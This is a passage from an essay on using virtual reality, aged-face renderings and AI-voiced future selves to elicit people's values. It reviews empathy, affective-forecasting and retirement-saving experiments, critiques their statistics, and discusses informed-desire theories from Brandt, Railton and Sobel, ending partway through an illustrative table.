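Other evidence on how long the effects last is limited and mixed. Herrera and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with one-week follow-ups. In one, people who cut down a virtual tree still had stronger environmental intentions after a week than those who imagined it or watched a video. In the other, people who briefly embodied a cow or a coral in virtual reality initially felt closer to nature than those who watched a video, but this difference faded within a week.

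*The Limited Benefits of Using Virtual Reality 360-Videos to Promote Empathy* (Martingano, 2021) reports a preregistered trial in which a film about child refugees raised emotional empathy only temporarily. The film improved cognitive empathy no more than an audiobook did, and it did not increase real donations. A 2020 conference poster by Martingano, Henritze and colleagues, apparently about the same trial, describes the rise in empathy as persistent but also reports no increase in donations.

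*Exploring racism in immersive virtual reality* (Cogburn, Bailenson and colleagues, 2025) studied 95 White, liberal students in the United States. Some used a headset to experience racism from the perspective of a Black man, while the control group did not. Immediately afterwards, the headset group reported more empathy and more awareness of structural inequality. All the students then took a 14-week course on racism, and by the end the groups no longer differed significantly.

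The control group may have caught up, rather than the effect wearing off. Students in both groups had changed by the end of the course, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, the headset caused a change in some students early on that the course later caused in everyone. Keeping some students out of the course would have been a fairer test of how long the effect lasts, and showing the control group a film would have been a fairer test of immersion. A headset may add little for an organiser who has 14 weeks with participants, but it might add more for one who has an afternoon.

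### The wrong lesson

Taking another person's perspective in virtual reality can also make people more prejudiced. In *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias* (Frisari, Kosic and colleagues, 2026), 160 Italians went through a virtual asylum interview as either a Black applicant from Burkina Faso or a White applicant from Ukraine. Before and after the interview, they took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces or words from different groups with good and bad attributes. Racial bias increased among participants who had been the Ukrainian applicant, but did not change significantly among those who had been the Burkinabé applicant.

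The researchers connect this with widespread ideas about which refugees deserve help. Perhaps sympathy for a White refugee strengthened the association between being White and being deserving. Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2022), in *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, note severe criticism of the test's validity, so the result needs caution. They also describe experiments outside virtual reality in which nine exercises reduced bias on such tests immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. An increase in bias might also fade within days.

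Still, other research is consistent with Frisari's result. Tassinari and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of prejudice in virtual reality and concluded that virtual contact with another group often helps but can make prejudice worse. The effect seems to depend on what happens in the scene. In experiments that Canet and Marin-Garcia cite, White participants with a Black virtual body became less biased in pleasant or neutral scenes and more biased in unpleasant ones. This is a problem for designers who want to convey hardship, because the most truthful scene may also increase bias.

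### One face in the spotlight

Empathy might mislead people even when a simulation produces it as intended. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and neglects everyone else. It tends to favor people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us. It is also insensitive to numbers, because nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand victims than about one. Bloom would rather rely on a more detached concern for people's welfare, guided by reasoning about what helps.

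Research on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one known person than to many unnamed ones, supports part of this. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. When the appeal contained both, they gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the story's effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment and did not find the identifiable-victim effect, so it may be less robust than its fame suggests.

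In the virtual reality studies, effects were also larger for some groups than for others. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's analysis, documentary films about refugee children raised empathy by 0.81 on average. In studies of people whom viewers may blame for their own troubles, such as homeless people and drug users, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.09. The films and measures also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to blame. But public policy also affects people who drink or take drugs, and they would probably gain least from a consultation that relied on empathy.

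Defenders argue that designers can choose whom a simulation encourages people to empathize with, including people the public usually ignores. They also argue that empathy for one person can extend to a group. Herrera and colleagues describe experiments by Daniel Batson in which people who took the perspective of a convicted murderer had better attitudes towards murderers in general one to two weeks later, though not immediately. Finally, they argue that respondents who get no simulation are also biased, because someone who has never spoken to a homeless person will rely on stereotypes.

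These replies address the objection about favouritism better than the one about numbers. A simulation could show users a rough sleeper, then a nurse, then a taxpayer with little to spare, but it cannot show them 10,000 people one at a time. The satellite view in Chung's Amazon experiment suggests that following the personal story with a picture of the whole situation could partly solve this problem. Researchers could easily test whether this picture would reduce sympathy, as the statistics did in the donation experiment.

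The disagreement is also moral. Bloom's argument is strongest for people who think everyone's welfare should count equally. Many people think it right to care more about their own family or neighbours, and for them a response that favours some people over others is not automatically a mistake. Partiality is harder to defend in a rule for a public service or for an AI system that millions of strangers use.

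### A few minutes and a whole life

Another objection is that a short simulation gives a false impression of what someone's life is like. Ventura and colleagues cite the critic Grant Bollmer, who argues that virtual reality is presumed to acknowledge another person's experience but doesn't do so in any meaningful way. Participants in Herrera's experiment could take off the headset and go home, but much of what makes homelessness hard is being unable to leave it.

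Simulations of illness and disability can mislead people. In one experiment that Herrera and colleagues describe, people listened to intrusive sounds for 15 minutes to learn what schizophrenia is like, and their attitudes towards people with schizophrenia got worse. In another, researchers covered participants' eyes to simulate blindness. Participants felt more concern for blind people but also came away with misinformation and stronger stereotypes. A sighted person with covered eyes experiences the first minutes of blindness without the skills that blind people acquire over years, so she is likely to underestimate how well they live.

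A simulation doesn't have to convey a whole life to be better than the paragraph it replaces, which can't do so either. But someone who has spent 15 minutes simulating homelessness may think she now understands it, whereas a reader knows how little a paragraph has told her. Designers could instead let participants watch and listen rather than play the part. *Virtual reality's promise in fostering empathy and compassion* (2026), a study of adolescents and ethnic discrimination, found that observing in the third person could raise empathy and compassion without overwhelming the viewer. Canet and Marin-Garcia found no significant difference between witnessing someone's life and experiencing it in the first person. If watching works about as well, designers can let homeless people describe their own lives, including what a 15-minute simulation would leave out.

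### Is a more empathetic answer a better one?

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist who worked on the homelessness experiments, told Stanford News (2018) that empathy is "something you can work on and turn up or down". This is both an opportunity and a problem for value elicitation. If a designer can raise a participant's empathy, someone has to decide how far, and the data on emotional empathy don't identify a correct level. For example, a participant who scores 5.3 on a seven-point empathy scale is no closer to the truth about housing policy than one who scores 4.8.

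Cognitive empathy differs from emotional empathy because people can be wrong about what others think or want. A researcher could ask residents of homeless shelters to rank what would help them most, such as lower rents, a private room or medical treatment, and then ask participants to predict the ranking. If participants predicted it better after the simulation, and those who improved most were also those who changed their minds about policy, that would be some evidence that their new answers were better informed. If they changed their minds and felt more sympathy but predicted no better, the simulation would have changed their answers without teaching them what homeless people want. Residents will disagree, so participants should also estimate how much the residents' rankings differ.

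Measuring how empathetic people sound cannot replace such a test. Queiroz, Bailenson and colleagues (2025) had people practise difficult conversations in virtual reality and found that participants' improvements in empathetic communication were not linked to feeling concern for others. An AI system that scored transcripts for empathy could count empathetic language as concern on a large scale.

Frisari's experiment suggests a further check: randomly assigning participants to different characters in the same situation. If people who played the Ukrainian applicant want a different asylum policy from those who played the Burkinabé applicant, the answers depend on the assigned character, and organisers should not report either group's answers as the public's considered view. Researchers should then ask again several weeks later, because a law or an AI system's default behaviour will outlast participants'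 immediate feelings. Even if the answers pass these checks, deliberately stirring people's feelings may still be manipulative.

All of this is harder when the people affected do not exist yet. Researchers have written letters in the voice of future generations to arouse concern for them, but no one can ask those generations whether the letters describe their lives accurately.

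## Do vivid simulations of the future change what people choose?

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own future feelings affective forecasts. They test these forecasts by asking someone how she would feel after an event such as a break-up, then asking how she does feel once it happens. Many forecasts are wrong, and a simulation of the future might correct them.

### Why people misjudge their own futures

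The best-known error is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly an event will affect us and for how long. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) identifies focalism as one of its two main causes. Someone who pictures an event underestimates how much the rest of her life will occupy her thoughts. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of a person planning a beach holiday who imagines the sunset but leaves out the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes.

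The second cause is that people recover faster than they expect. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, an electoral defeat or a failure to get tenure. Gilbert and colleagues attribute this to a "psychological immune system", a set of mental habits that soften bad news without our noticing.

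The size of the impact bias is in dispute. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of it comes from the questionnaires. People predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Predictions are more accurate when both questions concern the event itself. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* adds that studies variously find overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. A designer therefore can't assume that people's fears about the future are exaggerated and that a simulation should calm them.

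A simulation could reduce focalism by including details people tend to overlook, such as sunburn on a beach holiday, if the designer thinks of them. It is badly suited to showing how people adapt to a new life, because adaptation takes months and participants experience only the first hour. A character can tell them that people get used to it, but they would have to take the character's word for it, and a written sentence could tell them the same thing.

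### A face fifty years older

Psychologists have tested this kind of simulation most often on retirement saving. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people neglect their future selves partly through a failure of imagination, and treat them rather like strangers. In 2011, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, tried to fix this by showing people their own faces, aged by software. They ran four experiments:

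| Participants | What they saw | With own aged face | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | Own face, aged or current, in a virtual mirror | $172 of an imaginary $1,000 put towards retirement | $80 |
| 21 people | Own aged face or a stranger's, in a virtual mirror | More patient on three money tasks combined | Less patient |
| 42 students | Own face on a web page, smiling or frowning as they moved a savings slider | 6.76% of pay saved | 5.20% |
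| 40 adults | Own face on a web page, with a neutral expression | 6.17% of pay saved | 4.41% |

All four results are in the same direction, but the samples were tiny and the first two results fall just short of the usual standard for significance in a two-sided test. The money was imaginary except in one task in the second experiment, where participants received a third of a randomly chosen payment. Hershfield and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

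The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of immersion, because everyone in the first two wore a headset and the last two used a web page instead. The effects were somewhat larger on the web page, so an ordinary photograph may account for the whole effect.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a much bigger test. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) studied 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund administrator. Half got messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older, and asking how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half got ordinary reminders to save.

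The researchers preregistered two main outcomes, signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. Neither differed significantly between the groups. The researchers then added a third outcome, one-time contributions, which 412 people made in the selfie group (1.7%) and 355 in the other group (1.5%). The margin of error for this difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.45 percentage points, barely excluding zero.

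Sending the messages costs very little, so even an effect this small could be worthwhile. But the comparison group was not invited to take a selfie. More than a quarter of the people who were invited took one, and a filter unrelated to the future, such as one that turned them into a cartoon, might have brought as many of them to the savings page.

Smaller studies also suggest modest effects. *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* (2024) reports a field experiment with 415 customers of an investment firm. A more vivid connection with the future self raised their intentions to save, but the effect on how much they invested was modest and short-lived. In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues showed aged or same-age avatars to 106 community college students. Those who saw aged avatars gave more correct answers on a test of financial knowledge.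 The avatars contained no financial information, so these students presumably tried harder or were more willing to guess, and they did give fewer "don't know" answers.

Seeing their own aged face can also put people off. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, followed 203 workers in Hong Kong for six months. Those who saw aged photographs of themselves felt more negative about their future selves, and these feelings predicted less closeness to the future self in the following days and less retirement planning six months later. The link was weak. Still, a vivid picture of old age mostly shows wrinkles and leaves out whatever makes being 70 pleasant, which is another example of focalism.

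The theory behind the pictures has had mixed results too. In *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, a survey of more than 6,000 Americans, people who felt more connected to their future selves also saved more, though people with secure incomes may find it easier both to save and to think about being old. Bartels and Urminsky (2015) reported in *To Know and to Care* that feeling connected to the future self affects how people respond to reminders of what else their money could buy. In a 2026 replication, the reminders worked but feeling connected made no difference.

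*Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making* (Quinten, 2020) reports replications of two experiments in which people wrote a short letter to their future selves, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. The letters reduced neither delinquent choices nor risky investments, even though in the investment experiment they made the future self more vivid by about 0.4 standard deviations.

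Imagining a specific event in one's future has a better record. In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould attempted three replications of experiments on people's preference for smaller, earlier rewards over larger, later ones. Images of poverty and thoughts of death had no effect, but imagining future events did. *It will be worth it, in the end* describes a study in which the same exercise led people to eat fewer calories in a food court. Participants imagined the events themselves, so the exercise required no headset or scenario designer.

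### Talking to a possible self

Someone choosing between two careers has at least two future selves to think about, while someone deciding how much to save has only one. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 and asked each to describe an important decision between two options that they were unsure about. Most decisions were about education, careers or moving. Participants said which option they were leaning towards and answered questions about their goals and values.

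Participants also uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face by 30 years, animated it and cloned the voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote memories for a future self who had taken one of the options, then used them in a spoken conversation with the participant that lasted at least seven minutes. A participant thinking of becoming a doctor met an older version of herself in a lab coat and could ask about money, family and regrets.

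The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One met only the self who had chosen A, one met only the self who had chosen B, and one met both. A fourth met both plus a third self, who had chosen an option C that the system invented. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, option C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to go on.

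| Group | Outcome | This group | Control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose option C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for the two single-avatar results are not below 0.05, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these results marginally significant.

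They are probably weaker than that. Seven of 38 people switched to A after meeting that self, compared with three of 37 in the control group. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.31. Elsewhere, the paper gives the control figure for option B as 2.7%, or one person, which fits the control group's total of four switchers. With that figure, the p-value is about 0.11. The experiment is too small to show that one persuasive avatar pulled people toward its option, though that would not be surprising.

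The other two results hold up better, with two-sided p-values of about 0.03. In the group that met both selves, about 21% switched to A and 13% switched to B. The totals alone would show only a small net movement towards A, even though a third of the group changed their minds. These people may have heard something that settled the matter, or they may equally have been so close to indifferent that any seven minutes of talk would have tipped some each way. People who switched reported weaker intentions to act on their choice afterwards, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

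The result for option C has a simpler problem. Nobody in the control group had heard of the option, so they could hardly adopt it. One in five participants took up a suggestion based on their own stated goals, which is useful to know because surveys usually restrict people to the options the researcher thought of. But a single typed sentence, such as "Have you considered teaching?", might have worked as well as a talking portrait, and the experiment had no group that received one.

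Every future self had also done well in life. The researchers designed the memories to portray the best realistic version of each path, so that participants could compare them without the system favouring one. This is even-handed but inaccurate, because a comparison of best cases favours whichever option has the wider range of outcomes. One participant was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading. The best realistic life of a currency trader may be very good, but most people who try it will not have that life. The design also can't correct the impact bias about setbacks, since the avatars had so few to recover from.

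Decisional conflict, meaning how torn and uncertain people feel about a choice, fell no more in the avatar groups than in the control group. Feelings of agency and of connection to the future self did not differ between groups either, though connection rose in every group, including the one that only thought about the decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that avatars may influence what people decide more than how they feel about deciding. This is worrying for value elicitation because an avatar may change a participant's choice without making them feel any clearer about it than someone who only thought about the decision.

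Participants said they valued the avatar's sense of purpose and its reasoning about how life had turned out more than its realistic looks or emotional warmth. People can misjudge what influenced them, but these answers are another hint that the content of a simulation matters more than the display. The researchers did not follow up to see which participants went to medical school.

### Letters from 2050

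In a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, vivid messages about the future did not change people's choices. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two accounts of the year 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which the public had rejected it. The control group read both accounts as lists of facts. A second group read them as letters from a stranger living in 2050, and a third as letters from their own child that used the child's name and home town. The child describes a wedding, which was held under trees planted in 2030 if the public had supported the policies, and indoors because of poor air quality if it had rejected them.

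| Average (seven-point scales, except donations) | Facts | Stranger's letters | Child's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the policy package | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Gave a $0.50 bonus to plant trees | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| How good the desirable future is | 6.26 | 6.47 | 6.46 |
| How likely the desirable future is | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |

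Empathy rose by more than half a point, but support for the policies did not rise. The margin of error for support excludes a rise of more than about 0.2 points, which is decent evidence that the letters did little to raise policy support among these parents. Support was already high, which left less room for an increase. The donation result is less conclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a drop of two percentage points to a rise of about ten. Letters from a parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

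Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, Powdthavee and colleagues excluded 768 who had not opened both scenarios, which left 1,654 for the analysis. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But the rule undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, as did the removal of queasy students from the yogurt experiment by Fang's team. The final control group had 659 parents, and the two groups that got letters had 515 and 480. If the three groups started out about equal in size, about 82% of the control group opened both scenarios, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups.

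The parents who finished reading two long letters may have been more patient, or more concerned about the climate, than those who gave up. If so, excluding those who gave up should have made the letters look more effective than they were. That makes the lack of any effect on support more convincing but the rise in empathy less convincing, because part of the rise may come from losing the least interested readers. The three groups had similar incomes, education and politics, which is reassuring but doesn't show that they were equally patient. Powdthavee and colleagues could largely settle this by comparing everyone they assigned, whether or not they finished reading.

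Writing a letter may do more than reading one. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 63-country experiment in which writing letters to future generations was among the most successful ways of increasing support for climate policy. The writer has to work out what to say to someone living with the results of today's choices, and no designer chooses the details for her. Quinten's failed replications are a reason not to expect too much, though they involved letters to oneself rather than to future generations.

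### A melting glacier and a town in 2060

Climate researchers have turned to virtual reality for much the same reason as the letter writers: people find it hard to care about slow changes they can't see. Powdthavee and colleagues describe earlier work in which first-person simulations of climate impacts raised people's concern and made the problem feel closer.

One of the studies they cite is less favourable to virtual reality than this suggests. Thoma and colleagues (2023) showed 142 people a short presentation of the Aletsch glacier in Switzerland melting over 220 years. Some watched in a headset, while others got a video, pictures with text, or text alone. Environmental concern rose significantly only in the headset groups. But the difference between the headset and the other formats was not significant, so the experiment does not show that the headset raised concern more than text did.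 A crude, abstract glacier also seemed to work about as well as a realistic one.

These simulations show people a future without asking them to take on another role. Future design, a method that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed in Japan, uses few or no images and asks some participants to speak as people who live in the future. In the town of Yahaba, some groups of residents discussed local policy on behalf of the present, while others imagined that they were living in the town in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint plan. Hara and colleagues (2019) report that more than half of the measures in the plan came from the groups speaking for 2060.

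In a laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues (2017), groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the groups that came after them. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the second, more sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to represent later groups.

That is a large effect, but it may not mean that the representative persuaded anybody. If each member of a group of three independently has a 35% chance of favouring the sustainable option, about 28% of groups will choose it by majority vote. If one member always votes for it, the group needs only one more vote, and the share rises to 58% without anyone changing their mind. The real groups talked before deciding, so some members may well have been persuaded. Asking each member privately which option they favoured, before and after the discussion, would show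 how many.

For a town council, it may not matter how the votes came about. Giving absent people a representative is reasonable, just as a court appoints someone to speak for a child. But the method is harder to interpret as a way of finding out what people value. A resident speaking for 2060 is saying what she thinks others will want from her, and she is also doing a job that the organisers gave her. Organisers should also record what she wants when she speaks as herself, and report the two answers separately.

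Future design avoids one weakness of the glacier and the letters, because participants invent the future instead of receiving it from a designer. *Looking Back From the Future* combined the two approaches by having people take the perspective of their future selves in virtual reality, which made them feel more connected to those selves.

### More wanted, or only more likely?

All these methods can change an answer without changing anyone's values, because imagining an event can change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the race.

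Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested. They also visited homeowners who could soon subscribe to cable television. They told some about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying them. Later, 47% of those asked to imagine the benefits subscribed, compared with 20% of those only told about them.

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A simulation provides a ready-made image that comes to mind easily. However, the effect can reverse when something is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked people to imagine catching a disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were concrete, such as headaches, but less likely when they were vague, such as an inflamed liver.

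This may be what happened with the letters from 2050. Compared with the control group, readers rated the desirable future as slightly better and less likely. Perhaps the details about vertical gardens and returning butterflies made them notice how much would have to go right. The likelihood question was also ambiguous, because a parent who called that future unlikely might have doubted that the public would support the policies or that the policies would work. Only the second doubt is a good reason to oppose them.

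The two changes could have cancelled out, so an unchanged answer could reflect two real changes. In Powdthavee and colleagues' statistical model, rating the desirable future one point better was associated with 0.62 points more support for the policies, and rating it one point more likely with 0.25 points more. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the stranger's-letter group gives a gain in support of about 0.13 points and a loss of about 0.10. These are correlations, though, and people may call a future likely because they already support the policy that leads to it.

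A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a citizen judges a policy by its expected value:

expected value = p × G + (1 − p) × B

Suppose a person judges a policy by its expected value, pG + (1 − p)B, where p is the probability she gives to its turning out well, G is how good she thinks that outcome would be, and B is how good she thinks the alternative would be. She is asked about a policy to automate most paid work. At first she sets p at 40%, G at 5 and B at −5, so the expected value is −1 and she says no. Then she spends a pleasant simulated day in the good version. If the day only raises p to 60%, the expected value becomes 1 and she says yes. If it only raises G to 9, the expected value becomes 0.6 and she also says yes. In the first case her values haven't changed, and she says yes because being able to picture the good outcome has made her more optimistic.

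Researchers can distinguish changes in what people want from changes in what they expect by asking about each separately before and after the simulation, as Powdthavee and colleagues did after their letters. The question about likelihood should distinguish whether a policy will be adopted from whether it will work. Researchers can also remove uncertainty from the question by asking, "Suppose it were certain that life would be as you saw it. Would you want it?" If a participant's answer stays the same while her view of the policy changes, the simulation has probably altered her forecast. Another method is to tell participants, at random, that experts put the chance of success at either 20% or 80%, and measure how much support differs between the two groups.

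Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants how accurate and realistic their future selves seemed, but they do not list a question about how likely each life was. We therefore cannot tell from the paper whether someone who switched to currency trading wanted a trader's life more than before or only thought she was more likely to get it. Only a change in what she wanted would be evidence about her values, and there are better sources for estimating her chances than an avatar built to describe success. A government consulting the public on AI could likewise ask people how good or bad different futures would be, and use other sources to estimate how likely those futures are.

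## Does experiencing an outcome make a preference better informed?

Suppose the researcher asks the citizen separately about what she wants and what she expects. The simulated day has not changed how likely she thinks the policy is to work, but she now wants a life without paid work much more than before. An old idea in moral philosophy suggests that her new answer is better because she knows more about what she is choosing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. By this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Before the simulation, the citizen knew only a life that includes paid work, so she was not a competent judge of a life without it.

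### Desires that survive the facts

The simplest theory of this kind equates what is good for a person with whatever she desires. Sobel describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Many philosophers therefore equate a person's good with what she would desire if she were informed. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each developed a version in which being informed requires something more vivid than a list of facts.

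In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. For example, someone's longing to be famous would be irrational if it faded after she repeatedly pictured strangers at her door and friends wanting favours.

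In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. This improved version, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed counterpart would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

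Railton relies on what the adviser would recommend because the adviser's own desires may not suit the person he advises. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle another hard problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

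Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* The researcher could therefore also ask the citizen whether she wants to desire more afternoons like the simulated one. She may crave them and still wish she did not, much as people crave another hour on their phones. On Lewis's account, what she wants to want is better evidence of her values than the craving.

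### The argument for a headset

These theories suggest an argument for immersive simulation. What is good for a person depends on what she would want if she understood her options accurately and vividly. That includes understanding what the options would be like to live through, which written descriptions leave out. A simulation supplies some of this, so, other things being equal, her preference after the simulation is closer to the one she would have if she fully understood her options.

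Shemmer defends the claim about descriptions with the example of choosing between two films. The chooser needs to know how each film would affect her, and she can learn that only by watching them, even if she already knows all about both.

Not everyone accepts that experiencing an outcome makes a preference better informed. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, quotes the philosopher Anton Tupa, who finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, an ideal judge could assess a life from facts about it without living it, and a long enough text could inform preferences as well as a simulation in a headset.

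Sobel gives the example of a person who has never tasted pineapple but would love it. No description of the fruit will tell her what it tastes like, but a reliable prediction that she would love it is enough reason to order it. A simulation is therefore most useful where no such prediction exists, as with a society that nobody has lived in. Its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

Brandt interpreted "other things being equal" strictly. According to Sennett, he excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each could bring in outside values. The citizen's simulated day breaks at least two of these rules. The fine weather and the dinner with friends induced a good mood, and the contented neighbour probably used evaluative language when he described his new life. Brandt's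 theory therefore supports a much plainer simulation than most designers would want to build.

Brandt also listed generalising from untypical examples as a source of mistaken desires. A simulation of one well-chosen afternoon could easily be untypical of the life it is meant to represent.

### One fact, many pictures

David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) criticizes the requirement that the facts be vivid. The same facts can be presented in words, a picture or a story, and these versions may all be accurate and vivid yet move people differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what a person would want with full information.

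For example, a designer could present the society without paid work as a chart of household incomes, an afternoon with a child, or a visit to a workshop where nobody under 50 knows the trade any more. All three could be accurate. The citizen might say yes after the afternoon with the child and no after the workshop, and neither answer would be better informed than the other.

A defender of Brandt could reply that she should see all three. But someone would still have to decide how long each lasts and which comes last, and those choices may also affect her answer.

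Railton has a partial reply. He thinks we can often say quite definitely how someone's desires would change if he learned one particular thing. For example, Lonnie would stop wanting to act on his craving for milk if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change in belief could be a series of such small ones, although Railton admits that assuming their order makes no difference is a "big 'if'". He adds that people who come to share more beliefs also tend to share more desires. If the informed adviser found several sets of desires equally appealing, Railton would accept that several lives are equally good for the person.

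If the citizen gives the same answer after the chart, the afternoon and the workshop, the differences between the three do not matter for value elicitation. If her answers differ, the researcher should report that she has no settled preference, rather than report only her answer after the most vivid version.

Repeated exposure may also change a preference without making it better informed. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt confuses psychological conditioning with rational deliberation, so his theory separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. A participant who replays a pleasant scene 20 times may come to like it more without learning anything after the second viewing.

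Exposure can also leave a bad desire in place. Sennett describes an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still wants to drink. If no amount of vivid information would remove the desire, it counts as rational on Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted that some desires people learned early in life would pass his test simply because they resist change. Sennett's underlying objection is that the test depends only on how a person reacts to the facts, not on whether that reaction is appropriate. The same gap weakens the argument for simulation, since people may change their answers because they react poorly to true information, or keep them out of habit.

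Railton himself saw that giving someone the information needed to improve his desires may disturb his psychology and alter the desires a researcher is trying to measure. He didn't think this was a reason to give up, since even asking people what they prefer affects their answers. But he thought researchers needed a theory of how the measurement interferes with the result, and they don't yet have one for virtual reality.

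### Can one person compare many lives?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that accounts based on full information are unworkable. If some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, an ideal judge has to experience every life she compares. Sobel later defended the use of informed desires.

She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she would not experience each later life as someone who had lived only that life would. A person who has spent 40 years in a palace will not experience a village the way someone who has never left it does.

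Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life properly, but her verdicts might contradict one another. She would still need some point of view from which to weigh them, and it is unclear whose that should be.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. As Shemmer summarises it, comparing lives requires the judge to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. For example, one person cannot experience a funeral as both a devout believer and a committed atheist at once. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against the usual form of Railton's theory.

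The citizen faces a small version of the problem. She has done paid work for decades, so collecting a child from school at noon feels like a holiday to her, while someone who grew up in that society would find it ordinary. If she had first spent a simulated day queuing at an office that had lost her income records, she might have found the same afternoon a relief, or she might have spent it worrying about the money.

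*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies from defenders. Beaulieu argues that a judge with a good enough memory could appreciate viewpoints she no longer holds. Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to settle ties. He accepts that the resulting ranking would be imprecise, like our rankings of ice cream flavours. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument assumes the ideal judge must never make a mistake, which no moral theory could guarantee.

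Mark Murphy notes that Sobel's and Rosati's objections concern full information, so a theory that requires less might avoid them. This is the most relevant point for simulations, because they would only need to make participants better informed, not fully informed.

This reply has a cost, though. A fully informed person has no reason to worry about what someone left out, but a partly informed person does. Learning more of the truth can even move her further from the preference she would have with all of it. Suppose three features of the new society matter to the citizen, and she underestimates how much each would affect her life. The simulation then shows her the full value of only one:

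| Feature | Before | After the simulation | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time with family and friends | +1 | +4 | +4 |
| No longer feeling needed | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Depending on the state for income | −1 | −1 | −3 |
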